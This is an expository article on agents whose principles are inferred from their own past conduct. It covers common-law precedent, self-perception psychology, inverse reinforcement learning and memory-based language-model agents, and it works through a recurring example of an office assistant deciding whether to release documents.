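# Agents whose principles are inferred from their own past conduct

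## An agent that learns what it values from what it has done

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a court or a program. Theories of choice usually take the agent's values as given and identify the action that serves them best. But some agents infer at least some of their values from their own earlier choices. They work out what values or rules would account for those choices, then decide the next case accordingly. Common-law courts do this openly and publish their decisions partly for that purpose. Psychologists have argued for half a century that people do it too, mostly without noticing. In the last few years, programs built on large language models have begun to do something similar by keeping files of their past work and consulting them before they act.

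### The loop

Four steps make up the pure case. The agent has a *record*, the stored history of its past choices with whatever reasons and circumstances it stored alongside them. An *inference rule*, some fixed procedure, turns the record into *working principles*, the values or rules the agent uses to decide now. The agent decides the case in front of it by those principles. It then adds the decision to the record, so that the next case starts from a slightly different history. Write $R_t$ for the record before decision $t$, $I$ for the inference rule, $P_t$ for the working principles, $x_t$ for the situation and $a_t$ for the choice. Then

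$P_t = I(R_t)$, $\quad a_t = D(P_t, x_t)$, $\quad R_{t+1} = R_t \cup \{(x_t, a_t, s_t)\}$,

where $D$ is the decision procedure and $s_t$ is the *stated reason*, if the agent keeps one: the considerations it cites as sufficient for the outcome. Values enter only through $R_t$. That is awkward for the very first decision, which has an empty record behind it, and every real agent gets past the difficulty by bringing in something from outside.

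Suppose an office assistant, human or software, handles requests for colleagues' documents. The assistant has more reason to release a document if the request is urgent or the requester works on the project, and more reason to refuse if the document is confidential or nobody has asked its owner. On Monday a project member urgently needs a budget sheet, which is not confidential, but nobody has asked its owner. The assistant releases it and records two reasons, that the request was urgent and that the requester is on the project. On Tuesday the same person urgently wants a salary file, which is confidential, and again nobody has asked the owner. An inference rule that uses only the reasons recorded on Monday returns the principle "release documents to project members who need them urgently", so the assistant releases the salary file. A more cautious rule returns a principle that covers only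 documents that are not confidential, which doesn't settle Tuesday's request. Whatever the assistant does on Tuesday, its principles on Wednesday will be inferred from its conduct on both days.

Suppose Monday's release was a mistake because the assistant had misread the requester's name. What this mistake shows about the assistant's values depends on how the record relates to them. On the *evidential reading*, the assistant has its values independently of the record, which is only evidence about them. The mistake is then bad evidence, and better evidence could correct it. On the *constitutive reading*, the assistant's values are whatever the inference rule returns from the record. If the rule turns the mistake into a principle, that principle can't misrepresent the assistant's values, because it is one of them.

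### Four neighbours

An agent with fixed goals may also keep a record, from which it can learn which methods work but not what to aim at. If the assistant simply has an instruction never to release confidential files, wiping its logs doesn't remove that instruction. Wiping the record of an agent that runs the pure loop also erases its principles.

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow its actions. The idea goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that actions that lead to reward become more likely. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the "model-free" variety as using rewards and punishments to compute the long-run value of an action in a given context. If the budget sheet's owner lands and is furious, a reinforcement learner lowers the value it assigns to releasing.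 In the pure loop, Monday counts as a release whether she is furious or grateful. The distinction is less clear once the assistant records her complaint along with the decision, because an inference rule can then take the complaint into account, and many language-model agents do store outcomes in this way.

Habit is closer, since it depends on the choice and not on its outcome. Thorndike also had a law for this, the law of exercise, which says that people tend to repeat what they have done, whether or not it was rewarded. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses an equation with no term for consequences, $H_T = H_{T-1} + \alpha(A - H_{T-1})$, in which each repetition moves habit strength $H$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a ceiling $A$. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas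 Rivera and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in 70 people who had six seconds to steer a character through four moves on a grid and hit a points target. Their model counts how often a person has already chosen each sequence of moves and multiplies a prior built from those counts by a term for expected reward. This combination explained the choices better than reward-seeking alone.

Inferring a principle from past actions is different from counting them. Under a habit model, ten releases make an eleventh more likely. An assistant that infers its principles might instead find that all ten documents were open to the whole office, and adopt a principle that leads it to refuse to release the first confidential one, even though it has never refused before.

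The last related kind of system infers values from someone else's choices. Researchers build such systems so that software can serve people who cannot spell out their preferences, and the inference takes more than counting choices. In one experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), human subjects watched an agent choose a doughnut shop more often than a vegetarian café, and most still concluded that it preferred the café, apparently because they had also formed a view of how it planned. An agent could apply the same methods to its own choices. An outside observer can be wrong about a diner for years without changing what the diner eats, but an agent that observes itself bases its next choice on its conclusion, and that choice becomes further evidence, usually in the conclusion's favour. Much of what is unusual about these agents comes from this feedback.

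### Courts, people and machines

In the common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States and other countries, judges' decisions are themselves a source of law, and fields such as contract and tort rest largely on them. In a judgment, the judge sets out the facts, identifies the disputed point of law, reasons about it, rules on it and announces who has won. The binding part is the *ratio decidendi*, the proposition of law for which the case is authority. Other remarks, the *obiter dicta*, do not bind. Judges rarely state the ratio explicitly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, so later courts have to construct it from the whole judgment. When new facts fall within the ratio, the later court must either follow the *precedent* or *distinguish* it, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference.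 Suppose a court has ruled that someone who received trust property without paying for it, in breach of the trust, must give it back. A later court may let another such recipient keep the property because she has since used it as security for a loan. Some courts can also *overrule* a past decision, declaring it wrong so that it no longer has force. Otherwise, the doctrine of *stare decisis*, "standing by things decided", binds judges even to decisions they think mistaken.

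This is the constitutive reading applied to an institution, since past decisions partly make the law. French doctrine officially denies that they do, and treats courts as merely applying the code. The encyclopedia sets out three competing accounts of what a precedent establishes: a rule, the principles that justified the result, or a judgment about the balance of reasons on the facts of that case. Each would give a court a different rule for drawing inferences from past decisions.

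Courts depart from the pure loop in several ways. The record belongs to an institution, and judges mostly read decisions that others wrote. Lower courts take much of their binding law from higher courts, and legislatures add rules that no earlier case contains. Most cases never become precedents, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. And a court that overrules a decision has to measure it against something other than that decision, which may or may not be the rest of the record.

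According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory of *self-perception*, people learn their own attitudes roughly as an onlooker would, from what they did and the circumstances in which they did it. Someone who sees a colleague stay late to help with the accounts, unpaid and unasked, concludes that the colleague cares about the work, but would conclude much less if the manager were standing over the desk. Similarly, an assistant who hands over the budget sheet with no one pressing her may come to think of herself as a person who puts the project first. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, note that psychologists still disagree about whether people store stable attitudes or construct them from memory when needed.

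People are far from the pure case. They feel hunger, pain and fear without consulting a record of what they have done. They also forget, and they can reopen any question they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this last point to distinguish private life from law. It says that individuals do not normally treat a past decision as a reason to decide the same way again, and use it at most as a short cut to the right answer. This seems right as a claim about deliberate reasoning. It is also compatible with self-perception, which, if it happens, affects what a person takes her attitudes to be when she starts to deliberate.

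A language model continues a piece of text and can take in only a limited amount at once, called its *context window*. A developer turns the model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs the tools the model requests and adds the results to the text, which the model then continues. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as this cycle repeated across many sessions. The history of observations and actions keeps growing but the window does not, so whatever exceeds the limit must be removed, as *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) explains. Developers therefore add an external memory, a set of files or a database, from which the program fetches what seems relevant to the current task, often by searching for similar text. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) repeats the comparison that made this design popular, in which the window is like a computer's working memory and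 the external memory is like its disk.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the arrangement as

$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$, $\quad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t)$.

The agent draws its action $a_t$ from a distribution that depends on standing instructions $\mathcal{I}$, the current observation $o_t$ and the retrieved memories $m_t$, while $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The memory $\mathcal{M}$ may hold whole *trajectories*, which are stored sequences of the agent's actions and observations on a single task. In the simplest systems, the model reads some old trajectories and continues in a similar way, so inference and decision happen in a single step and no separate part of the system holds the working principles. Luo and colleagues reserve the word "experience" for systems that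 compress many similar trajectories into general rules, and those rules could be identified as $P_t$.

Even agents that consult a memory of their past conduct don't draw their principles from it alone. Their weights carry dispositions from training, their instructions come from a developer, and their memory typically includes rule files that people wrote. Retrieval is also incomplete. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best existing memory system included only 79 per cent of a project's shared memory in the first recall of every related task, and another included 58 per cent. When a court overlooks a binding case, somebody can appeal the error, but an agent that misses a fifth of its past is working normally. Because such systems keep no record of the text they assembled, nobody can easily reconstruct which past acts influenced a decision.

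Social simulation has come closest to building this loop deliberately. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented a software library called Concordia in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). Its simulated people act by answering three questions: what sort of situation they are in, what sort of person they are, and how someone like that would behave there. The program draws the answers from the simulated person's memory and feeds them to the model that chooses the action. It then stores the outcome in memory, and the next round starts from there. Because a new character has no past conduct to draw on, the software invents a set of formative memories for it before the simulation starts. Matyas and colleagues later used the same three questions for a "Bem actor", which infers its attitudes mainly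 from its own behaviour.

### From "Cached Selves" to imputed goals

Outside law and psychology the idea has a short history, much of it on blogs. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk posted *Cached Selves* on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality and artificial intelligence. The essay argues that the brain builds a self-image from what it remembers a person saying and doing, and that the person then tends to live up to it. Even insincere remarks, such as polite praise for a friend's poem or a lie told for a small advantage, shape the self-image if no obvious outside pressure explains them. Some of the suggested remedies limit what goes into the self-image, such as not signing petitions. Others change what a person infers from past acts, such as regarding one as belonging to a different context. The essay relied on experiments in social psychology, and a note added in 2021 warns that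 most studies of priming, a related effect, probably failed to replicate. The note's author still found the remedies useful but told readers not to believe in them because of the studies.

*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) formalizes this idea with a program that starts with no representation of its goals. The program observes its own behaviour, records each action and each state of its world as simple logical statements, and learns a set of conditions that its behaviour could be described as striving to bring about. The paper distinguishes systems that only interpret themselves as having goals from systems that *adopt* those goals, meaning that the goals go on to shape their behaviour. A program that stops at interpretation has an inference rule and a set of principles, but chooses its actions by other means.

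Seven years later, tsvibt (2022) proposed in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* that people get many of their values by both moves together, imputing a goal to their past behaviour and then adopting it. Each adopted goal shapes the behaviour that the person interprets next, so the process repeats. tsvibt presents the essay as research notes and acknowledges that the hypothesis is hard to tell apart from rival explanations. Any stretch of past behaviour also fits many goals. tsvibt quotes a colleague's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion", but does not settle how a person picks one goal over the others.

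## How a principle is inferred from a record of choices

Monday's release of the budget sheet fits many principles. The four features the assistant considers (urgency, project membership, confidentiality and whether anyone has asked the owner) make sixteen kinds of request. A principle in its simplest form is a list of which of the sixteen to grant. There are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such lists, and Monday's release rules out half of them. Of the 32,768 left, half include Tuesday's request for the salary file and half don't, so the record alone can't determine whether to release the file.

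Most of those lists are silly. Suppose the assistant throws out every list on which any of the four features ever counts in the wrong direction, as when urgency counts against release. Only 148 of the remaining lists fit Monday's choices. The assistant would release the salary file under 84 of them and refuse under the other 64. Nearly all of that narrowing came from the assumption about which direction each feature counts in, and that assumption didn't come from the record. Real requests also differ in far more than four ways, so the record will never cover every kind of request.

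The same choices can serve different goals. An assistant that releases documents may do so to help the project, to be liked, or to clear its inbox.

### Updating on one's own choices

Machine-learning researchers call the task of inferring goals from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. The goal takes the form of a *reward function*, which scores situations or actions, and the behaviour takes the form of a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each observed choice as evidence about the reward function. Their model assumes that the agent is trying to maximize its reward but sometimes errs, and that better actions are exponentially more likely:

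$P(a \mid s, R) = \dfrac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}$, $\qquad P(R \mid O) \propto P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$.

Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well is $\alpha$, the probability of the reward function $R$ before any observation is $P(R)$, and the list of observed choices is $O$. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this model of choice, under its usual name of Boltzmann rationality.

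The assistant can apply the formula to her choice on Monday. She considers two principles, "keep the project moving" and "leave documents under their owners' control", and starts from even odds. Suppose that under the project principle, releasing the budget sheet scores 2.2 points more than refusing, and under the owner principle it scores 0.85 points less. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent with the project principle would release the sheet 90 per cent of the time, and one with the owner principle 30 per cent. The release favours the project principle by 3 to 1, so that principle is now 75 per cent probable. The strength of this evidence depends on how competent she assumes she was. With $\alpha = 2$, the same release favours the project principle by about 6.4 to 1, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is no evidence for either principle.

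She doesn't have to settle on one principle before acting. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent unsure which reward function is right minimizes its expected loss by acting on the probability-weighted mean of the candidates. Suppose that under the project principle, releasing the salary file scores 2.2 points more than refusing, but under the owner principle it scores 8 points less. The mean advantage of releasing is $0.75 \times 2.2 - 0.25 \times 8 = -0.35$, so she should refuse, even though she thinks the project principle is three times as probable as the owner principle.

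An agent may also have still been learning the job when it made its early choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied an observer who tries to infer such a learner's aims by watching it. They proved guarantees for some kinds of learner and some inference methods, and showed that in other settings no guarantee is possible.

### Goals and errors behind the same behaviour

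The choice of $\alpha$ is a small instance of a deeper problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, which is more than any record could contain. Even then, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, so more observation can't rule any of them out. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$.

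The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found three absurd pairs close to the minimum. Applied to the assistant, they are these:

- She wants nothing and simply does what she does.
- She wants, in each situation, to perform exactly the act she performs, and always succeeds.
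- She wants to avoid each of those acts, and always fails.

Any compatible pair already contains enough information to produce the policy, and a few short instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs. A sensible account of a person has to include much more, such as how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number sways the prices people then put on goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that sensible accounts are longer, but did not prove it. They also had to assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one can make anything short.

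The result about opposites is harder to avoid. If a goal $R$ and a way of pursuing it $p$ together fit the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the agent has the opposite goal and pursues it in the opposite way. For example, an assistant who skilfully helps the project behaves identically to one who wants to wreck it but always picks the wrong means. The two descriptions are about equally long, since the second adds only a couple of minus signs, and penalizing long running times doesn't separate them either.

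Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inference requires *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. A strong enough assumption can remove almost all the ambiguity. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) assumes a specific model of people who rationalize their choices after the fact, and proves that their choices then determine both their underlying utility and their available rationales, apart from the scale of measurement. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion because the model supplies the normative assumptions.

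The inferred goal can be wrong if the assumed model of choice is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every practical model of human choice is somewhat wrong, so it is important to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. They cite experiments in which a wrong model did lead to large errors, though the errors shrank as the model became more realistic.

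An agent studying itself might hope to do better than an outsider by looking at how it decided. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the better hand. For this decision, the two goals are exact opposites. Her decision procedure could show which goal she has, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. That works only if the parts of the procedure are labelled accurately. Stated reasons in a record can help in the same way, but they are also labels, written by the agent itself, and may be inaccurate.

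### Goals imputed to past behaviour

tsvibt describes people as performing inverse reinforcement learning on themselves, and calls the products Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos goals, or FIAT goals (*telos* is Greek for an end or purpose). The process starts from inborn tendencies. Infants take a special interest in snakes and spiders without clearly fearing them, yet many adults are afraid of them. On the FIAT account, the growing child notices this attention, concludes that these creatures must matter, guesses that they matter because they are dangerous, and from then on treats them as dangerous. The fear of death might arise from a wider pattern. A person already avoids pain, illness, isolation and helplessness, and death looks like the extreme of them all.

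Other examples begin with deliberate acts. People who have agreed to display a small sign in their front yard are much more likely to accept a big ugly one with a similar message, perhaps because agreeing to the first persuaded them that they care about the cause. Someone who has sunk money into a failing venture may treat the investment as evidence that the venture is worthwhile.

tsvibt doubts that these cases support the hypothesis very strongly. Why wouldn't a child's interest in snakes lead her to conclude that they are good to eat? Infants are also fascinated by faces, and few grow up to regard faces as threats. A good deed sometimes makes people feel entitled to a bad one, which is the reverse of what the yard signs suggest. And a narrower tendency to stick with stored plans could explain sunk costs, although tsvibt adds that evolution might have produced that tendency because it does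 roughly what FIAT would do.

One possible test compares FIAT with signalling, in which people only pretend to hold a value to impress others. FIAT strongly predicts that a person will keep acting on the value after the audience leaves, while signalling predicts this only weakly. But a signaller may also carry on for fear of being found out, so the test is less decisive than it appears.

If a hypothesis fits both a story about snakes as threats and one about snakes as food, it lacks a rule for choosing between them, and "interpretation needs a criterion". Bem's theory of self-perception also lacks such a rule because he specified no concrete inference procedure. Matyas and colleagues therefore had to borrow one from other researchers to build their simulated version.

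### Simplicity, prediction and pressure

Choosing the simplest principle works badly on short records, even setting aside the question of planners. The simplest principle that fits Monday's choices is "release everything". The assistant's first refusal would rule that out, and the simplest principle that fits a long and varied record may be quite sensible. But an agent acts on its principles from the start, and if it starts with "release everything", it will never make the refusal that would rule that principle out.

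Predictive fit selects the principle that makes the agent's choices most probable. Hornsby and Love (2020) used this criterion to model human preference in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*. Their model represents each option by its attributes, such as a beer's taste and branding, and a person's preference as an ideal point among those attributes. After each choice, the model slightly adjusts the ideal point and the attention given to each attribute to make the same choice more likely next time. In a simulation that started with neutral preferences, a few early chance choices led to a strong preference, an example of how long-run feedback produces path dependence.

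Hornsby and Love also tested the idea on 953 Americans, who voted for one of two fictional candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether he liked cats or dogs. The chosen candidate then revealed a randomly assigned view on abortion, immigration or trade. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the right-wing view, participants' median answer was 56 if their candidate took that view and 39 if he took the left-wing one. The effect was large among Republicans but not statistically significant among Democrats. Participants answered immediately, with their candidate's face beside the scale, so some of the shift may have been temporary loyalty to the candidate.

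Good prediction is also too easy to achieve for an agent that acts on its inferences. If the assistant adopts the project principle on Monday, that principle will predict her behaviour well for the rest of the week because she is following it. The owner principle would have predicted her behaviour just as well if she had adopted it instead.

Another criterion gives less weight to choices made under pressure. In the Bayesian formula, this means using a separate $\alpha_i$ for each choice and lowering it when something other than preference explains the act. If a manager was standing over the assistant when she released a file, the assistant can set $\alpha_i$ near zero for that choice. Sela, Berger and Kim (2017), in *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice*, propose that people likewise treat acts of self-control as weaker evidence of their own preferences, because restraint often serves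 norms or long-term considerations over personal desires. This is a mistake if the person counts those norms and considerations, rather than the desires, as her own. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* raises the same difficulty with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that allows for biases can infer that this person prefers not to smoke, whereas one that treats choices as nearly optimal infers that the person loves smoking.

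Discounting also requires the agent to know about the pressure. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, argue that people often overlook how much passing circumstances affect them, attribute the resulting behaviour to stable preferences, and may later act on those supposed preferences. Recording the circumstances of each choice would help, but somebody has to decide which circumstances to record.

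A sensible inference rule would probably combine all three criteria, but each still depends on assumptions that the record does not contain.

### An accidental release

Such assumptions are good on the evidential reading if they tend to lead to the agent's actual values, whereas on the constitutive reading they help determine what those values are.

Whether a mistaken release is evidence about the assistant's principles depends on the kind of mistake. If she misread a name and thought the requester was on the project, the release is still good evidence about how she treats project members, as long as the record shows what she believed. If she meant to refuse and clicked the wrong button, then on the evidential reading the click is no evidence about her values, and if she knows what happened she should return from 75 per cent to even odds. If she knows only that one decision in five is a random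 slip, equally likely to release or refuse, the release favours the project principle by about 2.4 to 1 and she should be about 71 per cent confident. If she never learns of the slip, she will be overconfident because she is mistaken about what happened.

On the constitutive reading, a slip that the inference rule counts becomes part of her values. A rule could skip entries marked as accidents, but nothing outside the rule makes skipping them correct, and it would still count slips that nobody notices. She can still be wrong about her values, but only if she misapplies the rule or overlooks part of the record.

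Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) in effect put people through this test in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*. Twenty adults rated 240 computer-generated faces. The experimenters then told them that two faces would flash on the screen too briefly to see clearly, and asked them to pick the one they preferred by intuition. The flash showed two identical dummy faces, so the pick could not reflect any preference. Afterwards two equally rated faces appeared, with one marked as the participant's choice, and participants later rated the "chosen" faces more highly than before. Ratings of the chosen faces did not rise when participants had to pick the face they liked less, or the rounder one. In the last experiment, the effect remained even after participants learned that their choices had been random.

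Someone who treated her choices purely as evidence would have dropped the new preference on learning that. Its persistence fits the constitutive reading better, although people who treat their choices as evidence might also keep the preference because they fail to revise what they had already concluded. The finding also may not be robust. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* describes a similar experiment with 44 people and pictures of landscapes that found no significant change.

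In the LessWrong post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell defend a version of the evidential reading that does not require a hidden object in the brain called "values". People have beliefs about their own values and sometimes find that those beliefs were wrong. For example, someone might think she values power even at some cost to others, then feel far more squeamish than she expected when she gets the chance to take it. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals are evidence about a person's values, and that those values are whatever consistent valuation best compresses the signals. On this view, her values have changed if ageing or having children permanently changes the signals, but only her beliefs have changed if the signals would have been the same all along and she hadn't noticed. The signal from a drug rush is better treated as a malfunction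 than as evidence of her values, just as a television picture that goes half blue suggests that the set has broken.

This gives the assistant a reason to dismiss her slip, because a record of a hundred refusals and one odd release has a shorter description if the release is treated as a glitch rather than a value. But a reader of the post objected that some people regard a drug rush as interference while others say they simply like the drug. The reader attributed the difference to how people feel about being someone who pursues it. Wentworth and Lorell also rely on a stream of reward that exists apart from conduct, whereas the pure loop contains only conduct.

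Armstrong suggested using an agent's model of itself to distinguish its values from its biases. His post *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* describes an agent whose valuation of an object shifts when it sees an irrelevant random number. When the agent predicts its own later valuations, it leaves the number out. Armstrong argues that this self-model may be the right account of the agent's values, in which case the number's influence is only a bias. The case is stronger if the agent, whenever it is aware of the effect, tries to keep its future self from seeing the number. By the same reasoning, an assistant who moves the two buttons further apart is treating her wrong click as an error.

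Armstrong accordingly defines an agent's reward as the one it models itself as having. A commenter pointed out that such judgments can waver, as when a philosopher takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it satisfies his real preferences. Armstrong replied that the matter is indeterminate in principle but that good judgments are possible in practice. If an agent builds its self-model entirely from its record, the self-model is the output of the inference rule, so Armstrong's definition makes the constitutive reading true of that agent.

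### One choice counted five times

Suppose Monday's release was deliberate after all, and so favours the project principle by 3 to 1. The assistant then releases a similar document on each of the next four days, each time because she looked up Monday's decision and copied it. If she treats the five releases as independent, she multiplies five ratios and gets $3^5 = 243$ to 1, or 99.6 per cent confidence, when the odds should still be 3 to 1.

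Ramachandran and Amir could multiply because they assumed that the agent's policy does not change with its earlier actions. An agent that copies its own record breaks that assumption, and the correct formula conditions each choice on the ones before it:

$P(a_1,\dots,a_5 \mid R) = P(a_1 \mid R)\prod_{i=2}^{5} P(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}, R)$.

If the assistant would have copied Monday's choice whichever principle she held, every factor after the first equals 1 under both principles, and the four copies add no evidence. If she copies only some of the time, the later choices add a little evidence. Suppose that on each later day she is equally likely to copy Monday's choice or to decide afresh from the values she really has. A release then has probability 0.95 under the project principle and 0.65 under the owner principle, a ratio of about 1.46. Four such releases raise the odds from 3 to 1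 to nearly 14 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent.

Any values that an agent in the pure loop might have independently of its record don't affect what it does after its first choice, so even years of consistent conduct would give it no more evidence about them than its first decision did. New evidence has to come from outside the loop, for example from a feeling of unease or from a disposition that a language model acquired in training. On the constitutive reading, however, the 243 to 1 isn't a false estimate of anything. Counting copies at full weight just makes principles harden quickly, which may or may not be a good way to build an agent.

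People seem to count the same evidence twice in perception. Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, asked people to classify the orientation of a visual stimulus and then estimate it exactly. The estimates were biased towards agreement with the classification, and a model that conditions the estimate on the classification explained the pattern well. Both judgments drew on the same stimulus, so the classification was not separate evidence.

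Counting each source once prevents double counting, but it can discard real evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave language models six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was correct 65 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how far reports from the same source shared errors. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, about 1.7 and then 1.3 as the dependence grew, and exactly one when they were copies. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so almost perfectly, which moved their answers further from the correct probabilities when the errors were unrelated. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the errors were unrelated, but better when the reports were copies.

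These reports were about an outside fact, and the models had information about how dependent the reports were on one another. An agent reading its own record would need equivalent information, so it would have to store, with each decision, the earlier decisions it consulted and how much it relied on them.

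## Precedent and what it requires of the next decision

A judge who reads an old case usually asks which decisions it leaves open to her now, rather than how probable it makes one set of values or another. An inference rule built on precedent therefore limits the next choice without requiring an estimate of the earlier judge's competence. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, describes the doctrine as a kind of logic by which decisions in particular cases constrain later courts facing different cases but leave them some freedom.

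### What a past decision binds later ones to

Suppose the assistant's record already contained one decision before Monday's. On the previous Friday, a project member urgently needed a confidential contract. The assistant asked the contract's owner, who left the decision to her. She released the contract and recorded only one reason, that the request was urgent. She later receives two other requests. In one, somebody outside the project urgently wants another confidential document, and she has again asked the owner. The other is Tuesday's request for the salary file, which comes from a project member, but nobody has asked the file's owner.

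If a past decision binds later ones to its *rule*, she must release both documents, because Friday's rule was to release whatever someone needs urgently.

If Friday's decision binds later ones only to its *result*, she must release a document only when the case for release is at least as strong as it was on Friday, meaning that everything that favoured release then is present again and nothing new counts against it. The outsider is not on the project, and nobody has asked the salary file's owner, so she may grant or refuse either request.

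If a precedent binds later decisions to its *weighing of reasons*, Friday's decision established that urgency outweighs confidentiality. She must then give the outsider the document, since only confidentiality counts against sharing it. She may still refuse to release the salary file, but she needs a reason besides confidentiality.

Some theorists hold instead that precedents bind through the principles that best justify past results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a court has to follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within its ratio, whereas the principles behind a decision cover many more cases. If those principles were binding, analogies would be binding too, but in legal practice analogies are not.

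### Narrowing a rule

Horty illustrates distinguishing with a household example. Jack and Jo have agreed to respect each other's decisions about their children. One night Emma asks Jo if she can stay up and watch television. Emma is nine and has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework.

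Max can complain that the house now has a rule that children aged nine or over may stay up. Jack can reply that Emma had done her homework. On the most common view among legal theorists, Jack has narrowed Jo's rule, which now lets children aged nine or over stay up unless they have not done their homework.

If Jack can rewrite the rule whenever he dislikes its outcome, it is hard to see how it binds him. The legal theorists Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson answered that a later court may change an earlier rule only under two conditions:

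- The change must narrow the rule by adding a further requirement.
- The narrowed rule must still support the original outcome, and the outcome of any later case that relied on the rule.

Jack's version meets both conditions. "Girls may stay up" would also have kept Max from the television, but it fails the first condition because it lets a girl of seven stay up. "Children of nine or over who have finished their dinner may stay up" fails the second because Emma hadn't finished hers.

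The third account of precedent explains why a court may improve a rule only under these conditions, which seem arbitrary at first because the court might reasonably want to improve it in some other way.

### The reason model

Horty developed that account into the *reason model*, starting from an earlier proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the definitions as follows.

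A *factor* is a fact that favours one of two outcomes. For the assistant, urgency and project membership favour release, while confidentiality and an unasked owner favour refusal. A *fact situation* $X$ is the set of factors present in one request. Write $s$ for one outcome, $\bar{s}$ for the other, and $X^s$ for the factors in $X$ that favour $s$. A *reason* is a set of factors that all favour the same outcome, and adding factors to a reason never weakens it. A *case* is a triple

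$c = \langle X, R, s \rangle$ with $R \subseteq X^s$,

where $s$ is the outcome and $R$ is the stated reason. The stated reason can leave out some of the factors that favoured the outcome, as Friday's did.

Each case ranks some reasons above others. If $U$ is a reason for $\bar{s}$ and $V$ is a reason for $s$, then

$U <_c V$ if and only if $U \subseteq X^{\bar{s}}$ and $R \subseteq V$.

In words, the stated reason and any reason that contains it outrank every reason for the other outcome that was present in the case. A record $\Gamma$, which legal theorists call a *case base*, ranks $U$ below $V$ if at least one of its cases does. The record is *inconsistent* if it ranks some $U$ below some $V$ and also $V$ below $U$. If $\Gamma$ is consistent, deciding $X$ for $s$ because of $R$ is *permitted* if and only if $\Gamma \cup \{\langle X, R, s \rangle\}$ is also consistent. An outcome is *required*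 if no reason present would permit the opposite one.

Friday's release gives

$\{\text{confidential}\} <_{\Gamma} \{\text{urgent}\}$.

If the assistant later refuses an urgent request and gives the document's confidentiality as her only reason, she ranks confidentiality above urgency and contradicts her decision on Friday. But she can distinguish that precedent if she refuses because the document is confidential *and* nobody has asked its owner. She then ranks the two factors together above urgency. Friday's decision did not compare that pair with urgency, because she had asked the owner.

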